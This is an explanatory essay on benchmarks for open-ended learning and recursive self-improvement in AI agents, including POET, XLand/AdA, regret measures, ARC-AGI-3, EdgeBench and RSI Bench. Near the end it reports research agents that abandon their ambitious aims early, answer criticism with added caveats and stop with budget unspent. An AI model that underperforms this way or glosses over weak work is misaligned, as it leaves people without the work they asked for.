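The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It maintains a population of pairs, each consisting of one course and one agent that is learning to cross it, and repeats three steps:

1. **Create courses.** POET makes random changes to courses whose agents are doing well. It discards results that are too easy or too hard for the existing agents and adds the most novel of the rest. When the population is full, the oldest course moves to an archive.
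2. **Train.** Each agent practises on its own course.
3. **Transfer.** POET tries agents on one another's courses and replaces the resident agent if a newcomer does better.

The original POET judged a course's novelty by hand-picked features, such as the width of gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) judges it by how the agents rank on the course. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with tall stumps. A course counts as novel if it produces an unfamiliar ranking. *Enhanced POET* also generates terrain with small evolving neural networks, which can produce far more shapes than a preset list of obstacles.

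To compare the two versions, they introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard, measured against every agent the run had produced so far, and the system later solved it. The first condition excludes courses that repeat what the agents can already do, and the second excludes impossible ones.

The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET but was still rising at 60,000 in Enhanced POET, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited range of obstacles. Because the enhanced version changed both the algorithm and the terrain, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

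ANNECS can also rise without any single agent becoming more capable. POET's agents tend to specialise, and 100 agents that can each cross a different course would give the same count as one agent that can cross all 100. Counts from different systems aren't comparable either, because each system sets its own limits for "too easy" and "too hard".

A separate experiment gives better evidence of growing ability. Wang and colleagues took 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs and tried to solve them without POET, using two standard training algorithms and the same amount of computation that POET had used on each course. Training directly on the late courses solved none of them. A hand-made curriculum that gradually changed flat ground into the target terrain also did much worse than POET on the middle and late courses. The comparison favours POET because all 15 courses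 came from the list it had solved, but it still shows that the late courses required skills that direct training did not produce with the same amount of computation.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the ANNECS count to tasks that a language model writes as code. Its version, ANNECS-OMNI, counts a task only if a model also judges it interesting. The full system scored significantly higher than one without an archive of earlier tasks and one without the model of interestingness. The comparison with the latter is partly circular, because the full system chose its tasks using the same kind of judgement that ANNECS-OMNI uses to count them.

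### Scoring agents across a generated space

A tester can measure how capable a single agent has become by testing it on tasks sampled from the generator and held out from training. DeepMind did this with XLand, a 3D world in which a task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on 11,746 generated tasks and 42 hand-written ones, such as hide and seek, all held out from training.

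Raw rewards were not comparable because the best possible reward varied greatly from task to task. Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's result on each game by the best result that a mixture of known agents could achieve, then reported percentiles of these normalised scores from the lowest up to the median. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well at every reported percentile and better at one or more, so excellent results on a few games could not compensate for failures elsewhere.

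| Held-out generated tasks | After two generations of training | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

A 10th-percentile score of 82% means the agent achieved at least 82% of the best known result on nine-tenths of the games. The median can exceed 100% because the reference came from earlier agents rather than perfect play. During training, the validation reference became stronger as each generation's best agent joined it. The test set's reference stayed fixed, which allowed comparison across generations.

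The XLand evaluation measured performance on the first encounter with a task. The evaluation of its successor, AdA, came closer to measuring adaptive capability. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added hidden rules to XLand, such as two objects that turn into a third when they touch. AdA had several consecutive trials at each task, with its weights fixed but its memory carried over. The score on the first trial measured generalisation, and the improvement by the last trial measured adaptation.

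AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had trained with at most six. Its first-trial score matched that of an agent trained only on single trials, so the improvement did not come from a weaker start. The team divided each score by the result of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. This puts tasks on a common scale, but AdA could score near 100% on a task and still perform poorly if the copy also did badly.

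On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA and human players improved at similar rates. The human players reported lag, so their scores are less reliable than their rate of improvement. People could solve one task that AdA could not, which required using one object as a tool to move another. XLand's generator almost never produces that situation, so a random sample of its tasks would probably have missed the weakness.

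Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended for only about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off. Both XLand agents learned from scratch in a single simulator. More recent tests use more varied worlds. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's agent practised navigation tasks in urban scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and it beat its earlier version on most held-out tasks in natural scenes. This is transfer to new environments of the same kind, since both sets of tasks were mainly navigation.

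*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes sampling from all the games that people make and enjoy, and comparing each agent with a typical human who has had the same amount of play. People keep inventing games, so this space can grow in ways that XLand's building blocks do not allow. *AI GameStore* describes its set of games as a very small first step.

### Regret and the worst-served environments

An agent's average score on generated tasks depends on which tasks the generator produces. Suppose an agent solves every easy maze and no hard ones. It scores 90% if nine-tenths of the mazes are easy and 50% if half are. Changing the generator's settings can therefore raise the average without any change in the agent.

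Reporting the lowest score instead doesn't work if some tasks are impossible, because every agent scores zero on those. In XLand, the final agent earned no reward on about 5% of the test tasks, which people could not have solved either.

Regret avoids this problem by measuring how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. For an environment $\theta$ and an agent's policy $\pi$, meaning its rule for choosing actions,

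$$\mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*} V^{\theta}(\pi^*)-V^{\theta}(\pi),$$

where $V^{\theta}$ is the expected score. Three example mazes show the difference:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent scores lowest on the impossible maze, but its regret is highest on the hard one, where it can still improve. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) based a training method on regret, in which a teacher looks for environments where the agent's regret is high and the agent learns to reduce it. If training reaches its theoretical end point, the agent's largest regret over all environments is as small as possible.

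Calculating regret requires the best possible policy for every environment, which is rarely available, so practical methods estimate regret instead. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that two common estimates favour environments where the agent already succeeds often, which makes training too easy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that even when regret is calculated exactly, learning can stall if the teacher keeps choosing environments whose regret cannot fall further, although the agent could still improve on others. An evaluation that tracks only the largest regret can likewise miss progress in other environments once that regret stops falling.

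A less extreme measure is the average result on the worst few per cent of solvable environments. Suppose one agent always solves 95 of 100 solvable mazes and never the other five, while a second has a 90% chance on every maze. The first has the higher average, 95% to 90%, but on its worst 5% of mazes it scores zero, while the second scores 90%. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) used this test, which comes from *No Regrets* (2024), on small grid mazes where true regret was available. Its own method, when it trained on high-regret mazes, did much better on the worst cases than any other method it was compared with.

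An agent's worst results are partly bad luck, so they understate its ability, which is the winner's curse in reverse. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 mazes and tries each one ten times, its observed success rate on the worst 1% of mazes will be about 9%. The tester should therefore choose the worst mazes from one set of runs and score them on another.

Nobody knows the best possible result for open-ended work such as software or research, so a tester would have to compare agents against the best known agent, as XLand did. A task that no known agent can solve then appears to have zero regret, so the measure could exclude the tasks on which a new ability would first appear.

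### Novelty without ability

A system can keep producing new and learnable things without getting better at anything. Arend Hintze built a deliberately simple example in 2019. Its agents moved around a grid by following lists of left, right and forward commands, and they scored more for visiting squares that few others had crossed. The lists became steadily more complex and varied. Hintze argued that the system met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution, although the agents' behaviour remained dull.

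Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, disputes that Hintze's system met all the criteria for open-endedness. The system could explore the paths its three commands allowed but could never discover a new kind of action. This objection rules out Hintze's example, but it doesn't give testers a number to measure.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the objection directly against the definition that Hughes and colleagues use, and propose an alternative based on reward. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts $\theta$ about the environment. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an action $A$ must reflect to earn that much on average:

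$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. If there are only 1,024 possible actions, the quantity can never exceed 10 bits, because 10 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The agent might keep learning other facts about the environment, but they would not help it earn more reward.

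Their open-ended example resembles an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, which is positive for about one in six, and the reward is the total value of the switches that are on, plus noise. An agent that considers only the first 50 switches can reach at most 50 bits, but one that gradually considers more can keep using new information to earn more reward. The definition excludes useless novelty, but so far it covers only bandits and assumes a known reward, which a system that invents its own tasks may not have.

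Recent tests of AI research agents report novelty and usefulness separately. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) records the share of an agent's changes that the experiment kept and the share that were new compared with its earlier ones. It measures novelty at two levels of detail, so an agent that tries learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 has three new ideas by the finer measure and one by the coarser. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) warns that measuring the distance between descriptions can make surface differences look like new algorithms, so it also uses a language model to compare the methods.

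The main argument for measuring novelty is that a fixed list of tasks cannot test for an ability that nobody thought of. POET's late courses support this, since nobody had designed them and direct training could not solve them. But once such an ability appears, the tester can save the task that revealed it and use it as a fixed test for earlier and later versions of the agent, as with the problems that a model writes for itself. A rule set in advance, such as saving every tenth solved task, would prevent the tester from choosing only the most impressive results.

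Such a test still covers only what the run explored. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found Go strategies that were simple enough for amateurs to learn and could beat superhuman programs modelled on AlphaZero. Those programs had produced years' worth of new ideas for human experts without exposing this weakness.

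## Fixed tests of learning and self-improvement

Even if a score for finished work reveals little about learning, a tester can keep the tasks fixed and score the learning instead. They could count how much experience an agent needs to master an unfamiliar game, track its progress over a long run, or measure how much it improves another AI system. Because the tasks and scoring stay the same, the tester doesn't have to link scores between versions or check a new judge.

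### Counting the actions it takes to learn a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry.

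Ten members of the public tried each game, which qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level, $h_l$, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent completes the first $k$ of a game's $L$ levels and takes $a_l$ actions on level $l$, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,z_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}\right),\qquad z_l=\min\left(\Big(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^2,\ 1.15\right).$$

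The official scorecards use this version, according to *OPINE-World* (2026). The foundation's report applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which gives slightly more credit for very fast levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has six levels and an agent completes the first four. If it matches the human baseline on each, it scores 10/21, or 48%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on each, it scores 12%, because squaring reduces the credit for each level to a quarter. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 4% of that level's full credit.

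Only moves in the game count as actions. The agent can reason or run programs between moves without adding to the count, and the leaderboard lists the cost of the run separately. The score therefore measures how much experience the agent needed and leaves out computation. Like Chollet's measure of intelligence, the score rewards learning from little experience, but unlike his measure, it has no term for prior knowledge. The designers tried to keep prior knowledge low by making every game new.

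### How much of the score comes from the harness

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game at human speed would have scored 4.8%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

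Part of that jump came from a change of harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's results with both, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard-harness scores for three newer models:

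| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but both GPT models are ahead of it on the best listed scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and GPT-6's 99.9% uses scores from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

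The standard harness may partly test how well a model takes notes. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning plans in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, the same model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, also from preserving reasoning and compressing the conversation.

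According to The Decoder, Chollet objects to harnesses that developers build for the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them and the cost. That seems reasonable if the aim is to measure agents, since an agent includes its harness. An agent that keeps its reasoning between moves is a different agent from one that discards it after every move, so their scores can differ and both be correct.

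How the game is presented to the model may also matter. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark lets developers present the grid as an image, as symbols or as a list of objects. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden games at launch, cleared every level of all five. It took 29 steps per level on average, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal.

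The foundation argues that the grid format does not hold models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers gave it a specially designed harness. This shows that a model can succeed with the grid, but it doesn't rule out that the grid makes the game harder. The text games are also inconclusive, because they could not fully reproduce the spatial puzzles and the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

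### When the games have become familiar

Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing models through their developers' servers, and the last 55 are for the foundation's competition. *Schema* (2026) notes that academics generally cannot access the hidden games, so papers report results on the public ones.

One of those papers reports a perfect score. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memento 3*, describe an agent that completed all 183 public levels with 44% of the human number of actions. Its model's weights never change. Instead, the agent learns each game in a loop:

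1. It plays a few moves and records what happens.
2. It writes its guesses about the rules in a plain-language rulebook.
3. It turns the rulebook into a program that predicts the next grid.
4. It accepts the program only if the program reproduces every recorded grid exactly and the model judges that it follows the rulebook.
5. It plans its next moves with the program, and revises the rulebook when a prediction fails.

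The rulebook is needed because a program can match the record and still follow the wrong rule. Suppose every wall so far has been in column 7. A program that stops boxes at walls and one that stops them at column 7 both match the record, but their predictions will differ once a wall appears elsewhere. Stating the rule in words makes it easier for the agent to notice and correct a wrong guess like column 7.

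This is a plausible way to learn, but a perfect score on public games adds little evidence that it works. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions, without any learning. Developers can also adjust a harness to games they have seen, and a newer model's training data may include discussions of the games. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed self-reported public scores of 100%, 99.9% and 99.0%. The foundation excludes public games from its official scores.

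The foundation also tested whether harnesses carry over to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. Results were either very good or very bad. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so this example shows uneven transfer, although the foundation concludes that such harnesses do not transfer to unseen games.

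Later results on hidden games are more encouraging. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition agents that record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. They reached 75.56 on the competition's leaderboard while running an open-source model offline. Faisal gives the winning team's final score as 72.56%. Writing down rules and testing them can therefore work on games the developers have not seen, and the method in *Memento 3* may well work on them too. Zhao and colleagues present that method as a route to recursive self-improvement, but it falls short of this in the strict sense because the model and the procedure that revises the rulebook stay the same.

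### Learning curves over long runs

The ARC-AGI-3 score reduces each game to one number, whereas *EdgeBench*, from ByteDance, records how performance changes during a run. Its 134 tasks include large software projects, research problems and formal proofs, and they took human experts an average of 57 hours each. An agent works on a task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time, or submit its work to a separate judge, which checks the work against hidden cases and returns feedback. The system also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result.

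ByteDance ran five models three times on each task and averaged the best scores so far. The averages closely follow a log-sigmoid curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the score the agent would eventually approach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that score, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. With a ceiling of 60, a halfway time of two hours and $\beta=1$, the agent scores 30 after two hours, 45 after six, 51 after twelve and 55 after twenty-four.

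ByteDance's explanation treats a task as many small pieces, where each solved piece helps to unlock others. In the simplest case, every piece helps every other piece equally. If $x$ is the solved share and $u$ is the logarithm of time, then

$$\frac{dx}{du}=\beta x(1-x).$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and it slows again near the end because few pieces remain. The curve above is the solution to this equation.

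The fit is useful for forecasting. When ByteDance fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted the remaining 5.5 with a typical error of less than one point. But an average of best-so-far scores over 134 tasks rises smoothly whatever its cause, so the reported $R^2$ of 0.998 is weaker evidence for this particular formula than it looks. Three other S-shaped curves did almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. Curves for single tasks have plateaus and sudden jumps, so the formula can't predict how one project will go.

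The formula also starts every agent at zero, so an agent that writes a good solution from memory in the first half-hour will have a short halfway time and look like a fast learner. ByteDance reports that learning speed has doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025. Some of that increase may come from newer models knowing more at the start. The benchmark's comparison of continuous runs with independent restarts is better evidence that agents learn during a run.

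### Improving an AI system as the task

A self-improving agent needs to be good at improving AI systems, and a tester can measure that directly. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, present 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research, such as choosing training data or making models run faster. Each task supplies a working baseline, a validation script and up to 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The agent can check its progress as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test that it never sees:

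$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{s-b}{s^*-b},$$

where $s$ is the agent's result, $b$ is the baseline and $s^*$ is the best result theoretically possible. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 63 of the 89 points that remained, or 71% of the gap. A result below the baseline gets a negative score, and an invalid submission gets zero.

Each of 13 models attempted every task three times. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pre-training tasks, which cover the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

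Those percentages partly depend on what each task counts as the best possible score. Some tasks use zero loss, where loss measures a model's prediction error. A language model can't reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the next word isn't always predictable. If an agent reduces the loss from 3.0 to 2.8, it closes 6.7% of the gap to zero, but if the lowest achievable loss is 1.7, it closes 15% of the achievable gap. Using an unreachable best score keeps the benchmark from saturating but makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. Reviewers also accepted only tasks that were still hard for frontier models, which lowers the average further.

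Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, reasoning that an agent capable of it would at least have to be proficient at these tasks. The low scores suggest that current agents could not run the whole process alone, but are weaker evidence about how much agents already speed up human researchers, who can choose the experiments and discard the failures. The tasks are also separate, so an agent cannot use an improvement from one task on the next.

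#### Separating the improver from the agent it improves

When one model both edits a harness and works inside it, a better result could come from better editing or better work. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by keeping the working model fixed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does all the tasks, while a second model, the "evolver", rewrites its harness over up to 20 rounds, using results on 160 tasks. The final harness then runs on 448 held-out tasks.

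| Harness | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Made by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

These are much larger held-out gains than in the Terminal-Bench experiment described earlier, where evolving a harness added nothing on new tasks. This is probably because the seed here had a command shell but no dedicated web tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and clean up pages. Search accounts for about 13 points of its 16.6-point gain. On the general tasks, its harness beat the human-made one by only two tasks out of 64, and each evolver had just one run.

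Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which a better harness tended to help. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 different harnesses, dropped the 397 whose scores did not rise with the overall quality of the harness, and favoured the most responsive of the rest. This makes the benchmark better at detecting differences between evolvers, but gains on it will overstate gains on ordinary tasks. The 12 harnesses came from runs by four models, three of which then took the top three places. Those three may be the best evolvers, but the selection could have favoured the kinds of improvement they tend to make.

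#### Giving the agent only a broad goal

Evo-Bench and RSI Bench give the agent feedback on its performance. *RSI-Env* (2026) also tested agents with only a broad goal, such as better reasoning or better knowledge, and no benchmark results. The agent with the knowledge goal raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from 82.0% to 88.0%. The agent told to improve at agentic work went from 12.4% to 14.6% on Terminal-Bench, a gain of two tasks out of 89.

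With benchmark feedback, the Terminal-Bench score rose to 18.0%, but the SimpleQA score fell to 65.6%, well below its starting score. Agents with broad goals also got worse at some things. A tester who measured only the target ability would have missed these losses, so a test of self-improvement should include abilities not named in the goal.

### What verifiable tasks leave out

In all these benchmarks, someone has decided in advance what counts as success. Researchers often have to decide that for themselves. They choose which question to pursue, judge whether the data are good enough to answer it, and notice when an idea is no longer worth the time.

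In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to produce their own papers on those questions, and the original researchers reviewed the results. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers.

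The reviewers rejected both papers. They were impressed by some of the agents' ideas, but the agents had dropped those ideas after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

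Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that some of them are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive. Their findings still agree with those from RSI Bench, where Yi and Gosai also saw agents stop early and test the wrong ideas. Better harnesses might fix some of these failures, for example by reminding an agent of its remaining budget.

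Verifiable tasks can still be difficult and important. A computer can check a formal proof, and Faisal notes that ARC Prize points to the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, as an example of what AI can do once a problem has a precise statement. The disagreement is about how much of AI research is like that. Kirgis and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why it matters. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 100 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

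$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/100}.$$

Research becomes about twice as fast if half the work is verifiable in this sense, and about nine times as fast if 90% is. A benchmark made only of verifiable tasks measures progress on the part that speeds up, but not how much of the work falls outside it.

The rest is hard to test with a fixed benchmark, because open-ended questions have no answer key and experts, whose time is scarce, must judge the answers. The questions are also hard to reuse, because later models may have read the original paper once it is published.

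### Which premises survive

The argument against fixed benchmarks had four premises. The first, that adaptive capability concerns how performance changes with experience, also underlies these tests. The second, that one score on fixed tasks reflects performance at one time, is true when the tester scores only finished work. But an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on everything the agent did while learning the game, and *EdgeBench* records the whole performance curve.

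The third premise, that agents with equal scores can differ in adaptive capability, still holds because a learning score mixes learning with prior knowledge. An agent that has played many similar games needs fewer actions to work out a new one than an agent that has never seen a game, even if it learns no faster.

The fourth premise gave four reasons why repeating a test doesn't help. Selection on the test is the easiest of these to address. RSI Bench and Evo-Bench both score the final result on hidden tasks, so tuning to the visible tasks improves the score only if the gains carry over to the hidden ones.

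Saturation is still a problem. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months. This is partly a limit of the scoring rather than the games, because an agent that only matched the human baseline would score 100%. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline on average. Comparing action counts directly could still separate the leading agents, at least until they approach the fewest moves needed to discover the rules.

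Environment-specific gains are harder to rule out, because developers can train for a whole type of test without seeing the hidden items. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks of coloured-grid puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number codes for colours, which its prompt had not mentioned. A developer could also generate thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The foundation made the hidden games different from the public ones to make such training less effective.

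Such training undermines a test of learning more than a test of skill. A coding benchmark still measures coding after developers have trained models for it, as long as its tasks are new. A test of learning works only if the whole kind of task is unfamiliar, and each generation of models may already know more about it. When scores rise, the newer models may be learning faster or may have less to learn, and testers can't tell which from the scores. They therefore have to keep inventing unfamiliar kinds of task. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.
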